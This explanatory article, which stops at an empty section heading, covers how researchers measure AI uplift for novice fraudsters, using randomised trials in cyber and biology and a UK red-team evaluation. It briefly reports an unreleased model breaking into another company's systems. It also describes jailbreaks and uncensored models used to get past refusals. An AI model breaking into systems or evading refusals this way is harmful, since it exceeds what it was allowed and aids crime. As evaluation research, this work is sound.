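# Measuring how much AI helps low-skill actors commit fraud and financial crime

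## What uplift means and why fraud is hard to test for

In research on the dangers of AI, uplift is the change in a person's performance on a task that comes from having access to an AI system. A chatbot may contain a lot of information about microbiology without adding to the danger of biological weapons, if the people who would misuse it could find the same facts in a library, or if their main difficulty is the laboratory work. Researchers therefore compare how far people get with the system to how far similar people get without it.

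Fraud, identity theft and money laundering have always required some mix of fluent writing, forgery, patience and knowledge of how banks behave, and a person who lacks these can now get some of them from cheap software. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of criminals who use AI to win remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. These reports are good evidence that offenders use AI, but we can't infer much about uplift from them because nobody knows what the same offenders would have managed without it.

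### The comparison and its baseline

A human uplift study is an experiment that makes the comparison directly. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a measurement of how access to an AI system affects human performance on a task, relative to a control group. The paper calls the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. Uplift can also be negative if people trust bad advice.

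Write p₁ for the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ for the share who succeed without it. Uplift then has an absolute form and a relative form:

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ ÷ p₀

Relative and absolute uplift can rank the same tasks differently. Suppose that on a hard task, such as getting a forged document past a bank's checks, 10 in 1,000 novices succeed without AI and 40 in 1,000 succeed with it. Relative uplift is 4 and absolute uplift is 3 percentage points. On an easier task, such as writing a convincing message in a foreign language, 400 in 1,000 succeed without AI and 600 in 1,000 succeed with it. Relative uplift is only 1.5, but absolute uplift is 20 percentage points. Reporting only relative uplift would make AI's effect look larger on the hard task, even though AI adds 30 successes per 1,000 novices there and 200 on the easier one.

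Counting extra crimes requires the absolute form. The ratio is more useful for noticing that a hard task is becoming easier, since a rise from 1% to 4% may be the start of a longer climb. But the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the results. In a trial with 100 people in each group, those rates would yield about one success without AI and four with it, and one more success in the control group would halve the ratio. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

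Both forms depend on p₀, which in turn depends on the baseline, meaning what people may use in place of the AI system under test. Developers have chosen quite different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets rules for when a model needs extra protection before release, uses unlimited access to the tools of 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's corresponding document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold. Mai and colleagues, who tested models on fraud, used web search as their baseline and relied on experts to judge what a search would find.

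Uplift over a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, includes everything AI has contributed since then. Uplift over a moving baseline, such as last year's model, includes only what the newest release adds, which may be close to nothing even when the cumulative change is large. A moving baseline is also hard to keep constant during a study. Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people in a control group can easily reach AI through everyday software, so a group meant to work without AI still has some access to it.

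The comparison also depends on whose performance is measured. For fraud, a low-skill actor is a person without training or experience in the offence or in its technical or social techniques. AI developers assume more skill when they assess weapons risks. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic technical background relevant to the threat, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Mai and colleagues come closer with "non-technical sole criminal actors", who work alone and have limited technical skills. But technical skill is only part of what matters, because someone who cannot code may be very good at lying, which is most of what a romance scam requires.

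Access to AI can change crime in four ways, which no single number can capture. It can let novices complete an offence they would otherwise have abandoned or bungled. It can improve the quality of what they produce, so that a message deceives even careful readers. It can reduce the time or money needed for the same result, which matters a lot to a criminal group that pays people to write to victims all day. And it can bring in people who would never have tried. An experiment can measure completion, quality, and time and money spent, but it is nearly useless for measuring how many people try, because the researchers recruit the participants and set them the task. Mai and colleagues cite a related criticism from earlier work, that tests of what models can do may give a wrong estimate of the risk when they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale.

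### The stages of a fraud

A fraud involves several steps, not all of which need the same skills. Mai and colleagues used the UK's legal definition of fraud and an analysis of real incidents to divide the offence into six stages at which a criminal might look for information: planning, research on targets, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. Their list leaves out cashing out, in which the offender turns a payment or stolen details into money he can spend. It belongs at the end of the list because a fraud that fails at that stage earns nothing.

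For security reasons, the researchers withheld their detailed account of how models could help at each stage. The difficulty assessments in the table are therefore general judgements about what each job involves, not experimental results.

| Stage | What happens | What a newcomer finds hard | What criminal sellers offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choice of scheme, type of victim and tools | Little, as known schemes are easy to copy | Guides and ready-made kits |
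| Research on targets | Search for people or firms and facts about them | Time and patience more than skill | Stolen personal data |
| Falsification | False profiles, websites or documents | Technical and graphic skill, above all where a bank checks the result | Fake websites and forged documents |
| Engagement | First contact, trust, then the request for money or data | Social skill, language and, in long frauds, many hours | Hired writers and callers |
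| Evasion | Avoidance of alerts at banks and platforms | Knowledge of controls that the operators keep secret | Advice and access to accounts |
| Scaling | Contact with many more targets | Organisation and automation | Bulk messaging services |
| Cashing out | Conversion of the proceeds into usable money | Accounts, accomplices and trust between criminals | Laundering for a share of the proceeds |

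Language and image models seem well suited to helping with engagement and falsification, which produce words and pictures. They seem much less suited to helping with cashing out, because it depends on other people and on accounts in the regulated banking system, which fluent text does not supply.

This unevenness matters because the chances of success at each stage multiply. Suppose a novice has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first six stages and a 10% chance of cashing out. His chance of completing the whole fraud is 0.9⁶ × 0.1, or about 5%. An AI system that makes the first six stages certain raises it to 10%. A system that only improves his chance of cashing out, from 10% to 30%, raises it to about 16%. In this example, most would-be offenders fail at cashing out, so modest help there increases their success more than perfect help at every other stage. Real frauds aren't a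 chain of independent steps (an offender who loses one victim goes back and finds another), but the example still shows the risk in adding up scores across stages as if each counted equally. It is also a reason to find out where novices fail before deciding what to test, and for most kinds of fraud nobody has published that information.

The table's last column affects which baseline to use. A novice who wants to commit fraud does not have to learn every job in the table, because he can rely on other people's skill by buying a kit, a list of stolen details or the services of a launderer. Web search alone is therefore too weak a baseline. If a model helps an untrained person build a false website that he could not have built from search results, the uplift over web search is large. Compared with a cheap kit that does the same thing, the model may not make him any more likely to succeed and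 may only save him money and trouble.

The criminal market is also an imperfect baseline. Buying takes money and contacts and exposes the buyer to the police, and sellers cheat their customers, who have little recourse. For a first-time offender who doesn't know where to buy, the only alternatives may be a search engine and a general chatbot. An older model is another alternative, and often a free one, because some developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and anyone can run a copy. A careful study of fraud would report uplift separately against web search, bought services and an older model, and the three results would probably differ.

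### Many small losses and one large one

How much harm follows from a given uplift depends on more than the success rate. Total losses from a type of crime over a year obey a simple identity:

expected loss = offenders × attempts per offender × success rate × loss per success

The formula holds exactly when each term is an average: total attempts divided by the number of offenders, successes divided by attempts, and total losses divided by successes. Everything then cancels except total losses. The formula is useful because it separates the quantities that AI might change.

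Suppose 10,000 offenders each make 500 fraud attempts a year, one attempt in 500 succeeds, and each success brings in $1,000. That makes five million attempts, 10,000 victims and a loss of $10 million a year. Now suppose 50 people each try once a year to cause a catastrophe, each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a success does $2 billion of damage. The expected loss is again $10 million a year, but it comes from one disaster every 200 years on average.

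Suppose AI raises each of the four terms for the fraud by a fifth. Total losses then rise by a factor of 1.2⁴, or 2.07, while the success rate rises only from 0.20% to 0.24%. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment would need over 200,000 attempts in each group to detect that difference reliably, and it still wouldn't measure the other three terms. The terms can also change in opposite directions. If AI doubles both the number of offenders and the attempts each makes, but clumsy beginners and alert victims halve the success rate, losses still double, though a researcher who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI had made fraud less effective.

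If the probability of the catastrophe doubled, from once in 200 years to once in 100, records of past events would not show the change until it was too late to be useful. Fraud is different because banks and police can learn from its many victims, even though the statistics are incomplete. This difference is the best reason to test models for weapons first. Society can also absorb many small losses and adjust to them, while a single enormous loss may be beyond repair, even if the expected losses are equal. These reasons support that order, but they don't make the $10 million of fraud any smaller or justify leaving fraud unmeasured once the first tests exist.

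In practice, uplift studies have given biology more priority than fraud. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, six concerned biology, the largest group. The other fields they name are software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and the social sciences, but not fraud. Seven of the 16 studies aimed at least partly to evaluate worst-case misuse by an attacker.

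### Fraud in the developers' frameworks and the EU Code

The large AI developers set out their priorities in written safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and the company must add protections. The current policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no such threshold for fraud.

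OpenAI gives the most explicit reasons. Its Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which the company defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI acknowledges that many risks fall below this line and says it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Three categories currently have thresholds: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be added, a risk must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI to the harm, and the relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, "net new" (impossible to cause with the tools of about 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

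OpenAI has not published an assessment of fraud against these criteria, but fraud fits the last one poorly, because losses build up gradually and banks, platforms and police have time to react. Whether fraud is "net new" is less clear. Fraud on a huge scale long predates language models, but OpenAI's wording covers outcomes that were impossible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". By that wording, a fraud that once needed a skilled gang and now needs one untrained person would arguably be new, so applying the criterion literally requires an uplift study.

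OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is the closest it has come to a ruling on fraud. The first version of the framework included persuasion as a category, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that its risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal. OpenAI said at the time that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The same investigators handle scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scammers and operators of fraudulent investment schemes who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and sounded less obviously foreign.

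A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets a lower threshold. The company uses it to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under the framework, a risk is severe if it involves a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage or loss "arising from a single incident". Fraud as a whole can easily cause $1 billion of loss, but it does so through thousands of separate thefts, so it falls outside this definition. The framework covers four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion. It calls its approach to this category "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release. Loss of control includes theft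 and extortion, but only where the model acts autonomously, so helping a person to steal would not count unless the help fitted another category.

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its thresholds concern the production of known chemical or biological weapons, the production of novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and fraud falls far short of that definition. The company says other risks also matter and addresses them through its Usage Policy (the rules customers must follow) and its research on AI's effects on society.

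The 17 April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation as its three domains of misuse. Harmful manipulation is the closest that any of the three companies comes to a category covering fraud. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google defined it in an earlier version as misuse of a model's powers to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Using a persuasive model to talk large numbers of people out of their savings might meet that definition. But the current text requires harm on a large scale, and persuasion is only one stage of a fraud. Google DeepMind (2025) explains in general terms that it addresses risks "in proportion to their severity". The April version also introduced a lower tier of thresholds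 for risks that are significant but not extreme. So far the company applies this tier to CBRN and to risks from automated research and misalignment, and it may add other risks later. The tier looks like the easiest place in these documents to add fraud.

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, follows a similar pattern. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that carry what EU law calls systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Fraud is not on the list, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) names public security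 and societal well-being among the areas they have to consider. Each company decides whether mass fraud is a systemic risk, and if it decides that it is, it must then work out scenarios for it.

These texts may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems and an upcoming model, Astra, had neared the highest cyber threshold. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that Astra had reached that threshold. Such events push attention further towards cyber attacks.

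The developers' preference for monitoring over testing has some merit for fraud, since real scams on a company's own service are better evidence than staged ones. But a company sees only its own users. No developer can see an offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, and Mai and colleagues got the most usable criminal help from open-weight models that someone had altered so that they no longer refuse.

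### Obstacles to a direct test

Testing for fraud would be difficult even if every framework required it. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, which summarises work by Mai and colleagues for general readers, notes that fraudsters hide what they do and that incident reports often omit which model the fraudsters used and how well existing defences worked. These gaps make records of past crimes a weak substitute for an experiment.

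Fraud experiments have no natural test of success. In a hacking exercise, the participant either gets into the practice computer or does not, and in a laboratory study, a biologist can check the sample. A fraud succeeds when someone who has not agreed to it hands over money. Researchers cannot let that happen, so they measure a proxy outcome (a harmless act such as clicking a link) or ask experts to grade the text that a model produces. Each substitute covers one or two stages of a fraud, and researchers have to make assumptions about the rest. Cashing out may well be where most beginners fail, but it is the hardest stage to simulate because a realistic version would mean moving criminal money through real banks.

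## Randomised trials in cyber and biology

Some human uplift studies on hacking and laboratory biology are large and careful enough to serve as models for a study of fraud. These studies also show that an expensive trial can easily end without a clear answer.

### How random assignment works

Comparing people who choose to use AI for a task with people who don't can overstate uplift, because the AI users may also be more determined or better with computers, and might have done better anyway. Suppose 30% of the AI users succeed and 10% of the others do. If 25% of the AI users would have succeeded without AI, then AI accounts for only 5 of the 20 percentage points between the groups.

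Statisticians describe this problem by giving each person two potential outcomes: Y₁, the result with AI, and Y₀, the result without it. The effect of AI on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe it, because a person who has done a task one way can't go back and do it for the first time the other way. When people sort themselves into the two groups,

observed difference = average of (Y₁ − Y₀) among users + [average Y₀ of users − average Y₀ of non-users]

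The part in square brackets is selection bias, which is 15 points in the example. If a coin toss decides who gets AI, the two groups have the same average Y₀ apart from chance differences, which removes the bias. The coin toss also balances traits that nobody thought to measure, such as patience.

In a small trial, random assignment can still put most of the skilled people in one group. Researchers can reduce that risk by matching people of similar ability before assigning them to groups. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system), paired 40 people mainly by experience, then randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI agent.

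A randomised trial also requires that "access to AI" mean the same thing for everyone who gets it, and that one participant's assignment not affect another's result. The first condition may not hold when models change from month to month, and the second may not hold when participants share tips.

Such a trial measures the effect of access to AI, whether or not people use it. Someone who receives a chatbot and never opens it still counts in the AI group, because moving them to the other group would reintroduce selection bias. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. This is good advice because most disagreements over the trials below concern one of those four.

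### The RAND cyber trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to find out how much AI helps non-experts carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half the participants had AI tools and the rest worked without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available when the trial began.

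The researchers divided people into skill tiers, with novices at the bottom and technical participants, some with a cybersecurity background, above them. Everyone worked on practice systems. The exercises covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The researchers arranged them into three attack chains, each a series of linked steps that make up a whole attack.

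AI access raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could fairly easily have produced differences of that size.

Rough arithmetic shows why an 18-point gain can be so uncertain. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 38% of those with AI finished the chain, compared with 20% of those without. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −2 to 38 points. The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates. If the tiers were equal in size, the 13-point difference would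 have a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly describe the evidence for larger gains among novices as limited.

The harder chains gave even less information. If nearly everyone fails with or without AI, the measured uplift is close to zero whether the AI doesn't help at all or helps too little for novices to succeed. Statisticians call this a floor effect, and any trial that asks novices to attempt a realistic crime risks one.

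Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These ratios were not significant either. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the people in each group who finish. If AI helps some weaker novices finish who otherwise wouldn't, those novices are probably slow, and the 2.2 ratio understates how much AI speeds up a given person.

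AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to keep going, or both. This early help adds few completed attacks if most people then fail at a later step, and the researchers recommend that future studies concentrate on the bottlenecks. Early help could still matter in the long run if people who would have given up on the first day stay long enough to learn.

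Refusals reduced the benefit of AI. Half the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models' capabilities and their refusals. That is the right measure for ordinary users of commercial chatbots, but the results are less informative about someone with an uncensored model.

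Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to a newer system, Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a computer by itself, using the Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. People in the original trial had eight hours and mostly failed the harder challenges. The prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the operators did little beyond restarting processes that had hung.

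This follow-up had no control group and no novices, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. But nearly everyone fails the harder chains without AI, and the agent nearly always completes them, so the estimated uplift is close to 100 percentage points for anyone who can install and run the agent. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that installation may still put off some non-technical people, though chatbots can help with that too.

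The practice systems also had no one watching for intruders or responding to them. In the harder test environment used in *Beyond Automation*, an agent running on its own, Claude Code with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. How far an agent gets without a skilled person depends a lot on the target, and banks, unlike the RAND systems, have people looking for attackers.

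### Two biology studies with opposite headlines

Early trials in biology and related weapons fields were small and had mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 randomised planning exercise with 15 teams that found no significant uplift, and a later trial in which access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53. A laboratory pilot with ChatGPT o1, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to produce significant results. Two larger studies followed in February 2026.

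Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked entirely on computers, answering difficult questions or completing programming tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. One group could use the internet but no AI, and had to avoid the AI summaries in search results. The other group could use the internet and several leading AI models, and could compare the models' answers.

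Accuracy was about 5% for novices without AI and just over 17% for those with it, who still got most answers wrong. That is an absolute uplift of about 12 points and a relative uplift of roughly 3.4 times. The headline figure, 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, p ÷ (1 − p), between the groups.

Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with practical laboratory problems, novices with AI scored 0.277, experts 0.222 and novices without AI 0.051. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison somewhat favours the novices.

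The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.492 alone, while novices with access to several models averaged 0.253. Perhaps the novices asked poor questions or could not tell which of several conflicting answers to trust. On one general test of very hard questions, however, novices with AI scored higher than the best model alone, 0.278 to 0.211. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate or understate what a beginner will achieve with it.

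The study has some weaknesses. Ten people without scientific training did most of the written tests, alternating between AI and no AI from one task to the next, so the large gaps on those tests come from very few people. Only the 47 people on the programming tasks were randomly assigned to one condition. Some participants also had experience of evaluating models or writing prompts, which the average beginner lacks. These problems are unlikely to explain away an effect this large, but its exact size is less certain than the reported decimal places imply.

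In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They were not given a protocol or told which materials to use. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

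This trial has the most careful design of the three. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI plus the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, so that training could not explain a difference between the groups. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous topics), which removed one of the complications in the cyber trial.

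Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). The confidence interval for the ratio of these rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate or cut it to about a quarter. The estimate was this imprecise because far fewer people succeeded than expected.

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
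|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when they chose the sample size | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and practised forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues aimed for 90% power, but with so few successes, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI didn't help.

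Other measures favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the cyber trial showed much the same pattern of small gains on many steps and no visible gain at the end.

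### Written answers and finished work

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two studies and infers that uplift may be much larger for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The inference is plausible. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

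The headline results, "four times as accurate" and "no effect", exaggerate the contrast because the first is an odds ratio for single answers and the second compares completion of a long sequence. A fairer comparison is with a single laboratory task on the same scale. For cell culture, the success rates above give an odds ratio of about 1.8, against 4.16 for the computer-based questions, so a much smaller gap remains.

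Lack of manual skill only partly explains why novices failed in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA assembly task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list before doing anything by hand. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group chose correctly and 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed. That count overstated how many people failed at the manual work, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%. Models had often given wrong advice at a stage that was purely computational. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial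 might well find more uplift.

In a real project, one wrong answer can ruin everything that comes after it, and a beginner often can't tell that the advice was wrong until weeks of work have failed. A model that is right 80% of the time scores well on a written test, where a wrong answer loses only one mark, but it gets through ten dependent steps without an error only 11% of the time. People can recover from errors if they notice them and try again, so good feedback matters as much as accuracy. A useful test of uplift therefore has to measure whether people reach a finished result, or at least whether they can catch the model's mistakes.

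### Problems that practitioners report

The difficulties in these trials are common. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, only one of whom worked at an AI company. The trials they had worked on ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The remedies they suggest come from experience, and nobody has tested most of them against each other.

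One interviewee working on a cyber study noticed that a model had started to refuse requests it used to accept, although its name had not changed. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the result describes a system that changed during the study. In the laboratory trial, participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 only days before the end. If participants use different versions at the same time, the comparison becomes less fair. Practitioners want developers to provide fixed, clearly labelled versions for the length of a study.

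Using one model version throughout a trial solves that problem, but the result is soon out of date. One of the laboratory trial's organisers writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial, which took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper automated tests that developers can repeat for each release. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to an existing trial is fairly cheap.

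People in the control group may use AI even when the study forbids it. The practitioners suggest locked-down laptops, blocked websites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end in which people can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the study's own devices and networks. Four of the 76 people in their internet group later reported some use of AI, and leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. A bonus for success gives participants some of the motivation of a real offender, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

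Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a growing number of software developers would not join their experiment because it might require them to work without AI. These are probably the people who benefit most from AI, so their absence makes the measured speed-up too small. One alternative is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours making a program run faster with either the newer model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. People are more willing to take part in such a study, but it measures only the newer model's advantage over the older one.

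*Uneven skill with AI.* An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot, and much more in the same person after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill when they recruit, balance it between the groups, or train everyone first. But even after four hours of training, 40% of the laboratory trial's AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failing cell culture is an obvious thing to ask about. People who used the models more also did no better at growing cells. Another interviewee distinguished how well people do with AI today from how well they would do after a few years of getting used to it. Trials measure current performance, but safety decisions often depend on how well people would do later.

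*Realism.* To keep a study manageable, researchers have to choose one route to the harm, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule it out on others. The students and professionals who take part also lack a criminal's motives and tolerance for risk. The practitioners suggest sharing libraries of tasks, scoring each sub-task as well as the whole, and asking experts before the trial how realistic the tasks are. They also suggest running AI agents through the tasks first to find faults in the design, though agents may behave quite differently from people. Where security prevents full publication, an advisory board can decide who may see which details.

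### How far these methods fit fraud

Much of this applies directly to fraud. Researchers can randomly assign novices to work with or without AI, block chatbots on the control group's devices, register the main outcome in advance, and record how far each person gets. The low completion rates in both the cyber and laboratory trials are also a reason to run a sizeable pilot, because experts predicted poorly how many beginners would succeed. If nearly all novices fail to cash out, a fraud trial that counts only completed frauds will have the same problem of too few successes to compare the groups well.

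The contrast between written and physical work partly favours fraudsters, because a scam message may be usable as the model wrote it, whereas a novice in biology has to turn the model's text into something living. Uplift could therefore be closer to the computer-based result at the engagement stage and closer to the laboratory result at cashing out.

A scam message succeeds only if another person believes it, whereas a practice computer responds to the same attack in the same way each time and a cell sample has to pass a fixed threshold. People differ in what they find convincing, and the same person may fall for a message on a busy morning and delete it in the evening. A trial would therefore have to sample recipients as well as novices, which affects how large it must be. Recipients also learn, so an effect measured early may shrink if everyone starts to receive fluent, personal messages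 and fluency stops being a sign of honesty. Blind assessment is easier than in biology, because recipients can react to a message without knowing whether AI helped to write it.

Fraudsters can make many attempts, so a trial of fraud has to measure the success rate per attempt and the time each attempt takes. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts and measured whether each person had succeeded by the end, which makes sense when a single success could be a catastrophe. But a fraudster who makes 500 attempts, each with a 1 in 500 chance of success, has a 63% chance of finding at least one victim and finds one on average. If AI lets him make 1,000 attempts in the same time, the chance of at least one victim rises only to 86%, while the average number of victims doubles.

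Speed was a secondary result in the cyber trial, and the estimate was uncertain. In fraud, a 2.2-fold gain in speed would let an offender make more than twice as many attempts in the same hours, even if no message became more convincing. Refusals may matter less in fraud than they did in the cyber trial. Three extra requests are a nuisance in an eight-hour exercise, but an offender who reuses the resulting text on hundreds of people has to make those requests only once. In a long romance scam each reply has to be new, so refusals could keep slowing the offender down.

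## The UK AI Security Institute's test of what models tell would-be fraudsters

To study fraud, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked AI models the questions a would-be offender might ask and graded the answers, which is faster and cheaper than a trial with human participants. In February 2026, Mai and colleagues reported that current models provide "minimal practical assistance" with complex crime, and that models altered to stop refusing provide substantially more. The evidence is stronger for the second finding, because the first depends on which models and wordings were averaged and on how well an answer's grade indicates what a person could do with it.

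### Three crimes, three offenders and 216 prompts

The researchers picked three crimes that are common in the UK and that police and policy experts considered priorities. In a romance scam, the offender wins the trust of someone on a dating site and then asks for money. UK victims lose about £106 million a year this way. In CEO fraud, the offender poses as a company's chief executive to get an employee to transfer money or reveal information, and the average loss is over £10,000. In identity theft, the offender uses someone's personal data to obtain things in that person's name. The risk model follows the UK offence of fraud by false representation. It leaves out fraud by abuse of position, such as theft by a trusted employee, which the researchers thought AI was unlikely to help with.

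Each scenario had three versions, one for each type of offender: a person with limited technical skills, a person who knows programming or cybersecurity, and an organised group with specialised roles. For each of the nine variants, Mai and colleagues wrote a conversation of 12 prompts, two for each of the six stages from planning to scaling. The first prompt at each stage asked for help and the second asked for more detail. During development, these pairs drew fuller answers and fewer refusals than single questions.

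Every conversation had two versions that requested the same information, one openly stating a criminal purpose and the other giving an innocent-sounding reason. That makes 12 × 9 × 2 = 216 prompts. The researchers ran them without a jailbreak (an instruction meant to stop a model from refusing) and with two jailbreaks, one public and one written at the institute.

The 14 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, and two were uncensored versions of open-weight models. The researchers tested several models at more than one reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The test used 1,674 different conversations of 12 prompts each, which the paper counts as 20,088 evaluations. The researchers ran each evaluation five times, so the percentages below are based on roughly 100,000 answers.

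The prompts did not change in response to what a model wrote. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it is a poor imitation of an offender, who would follow up on a promising answer and try to get round a refusal.

### What the two scales measure

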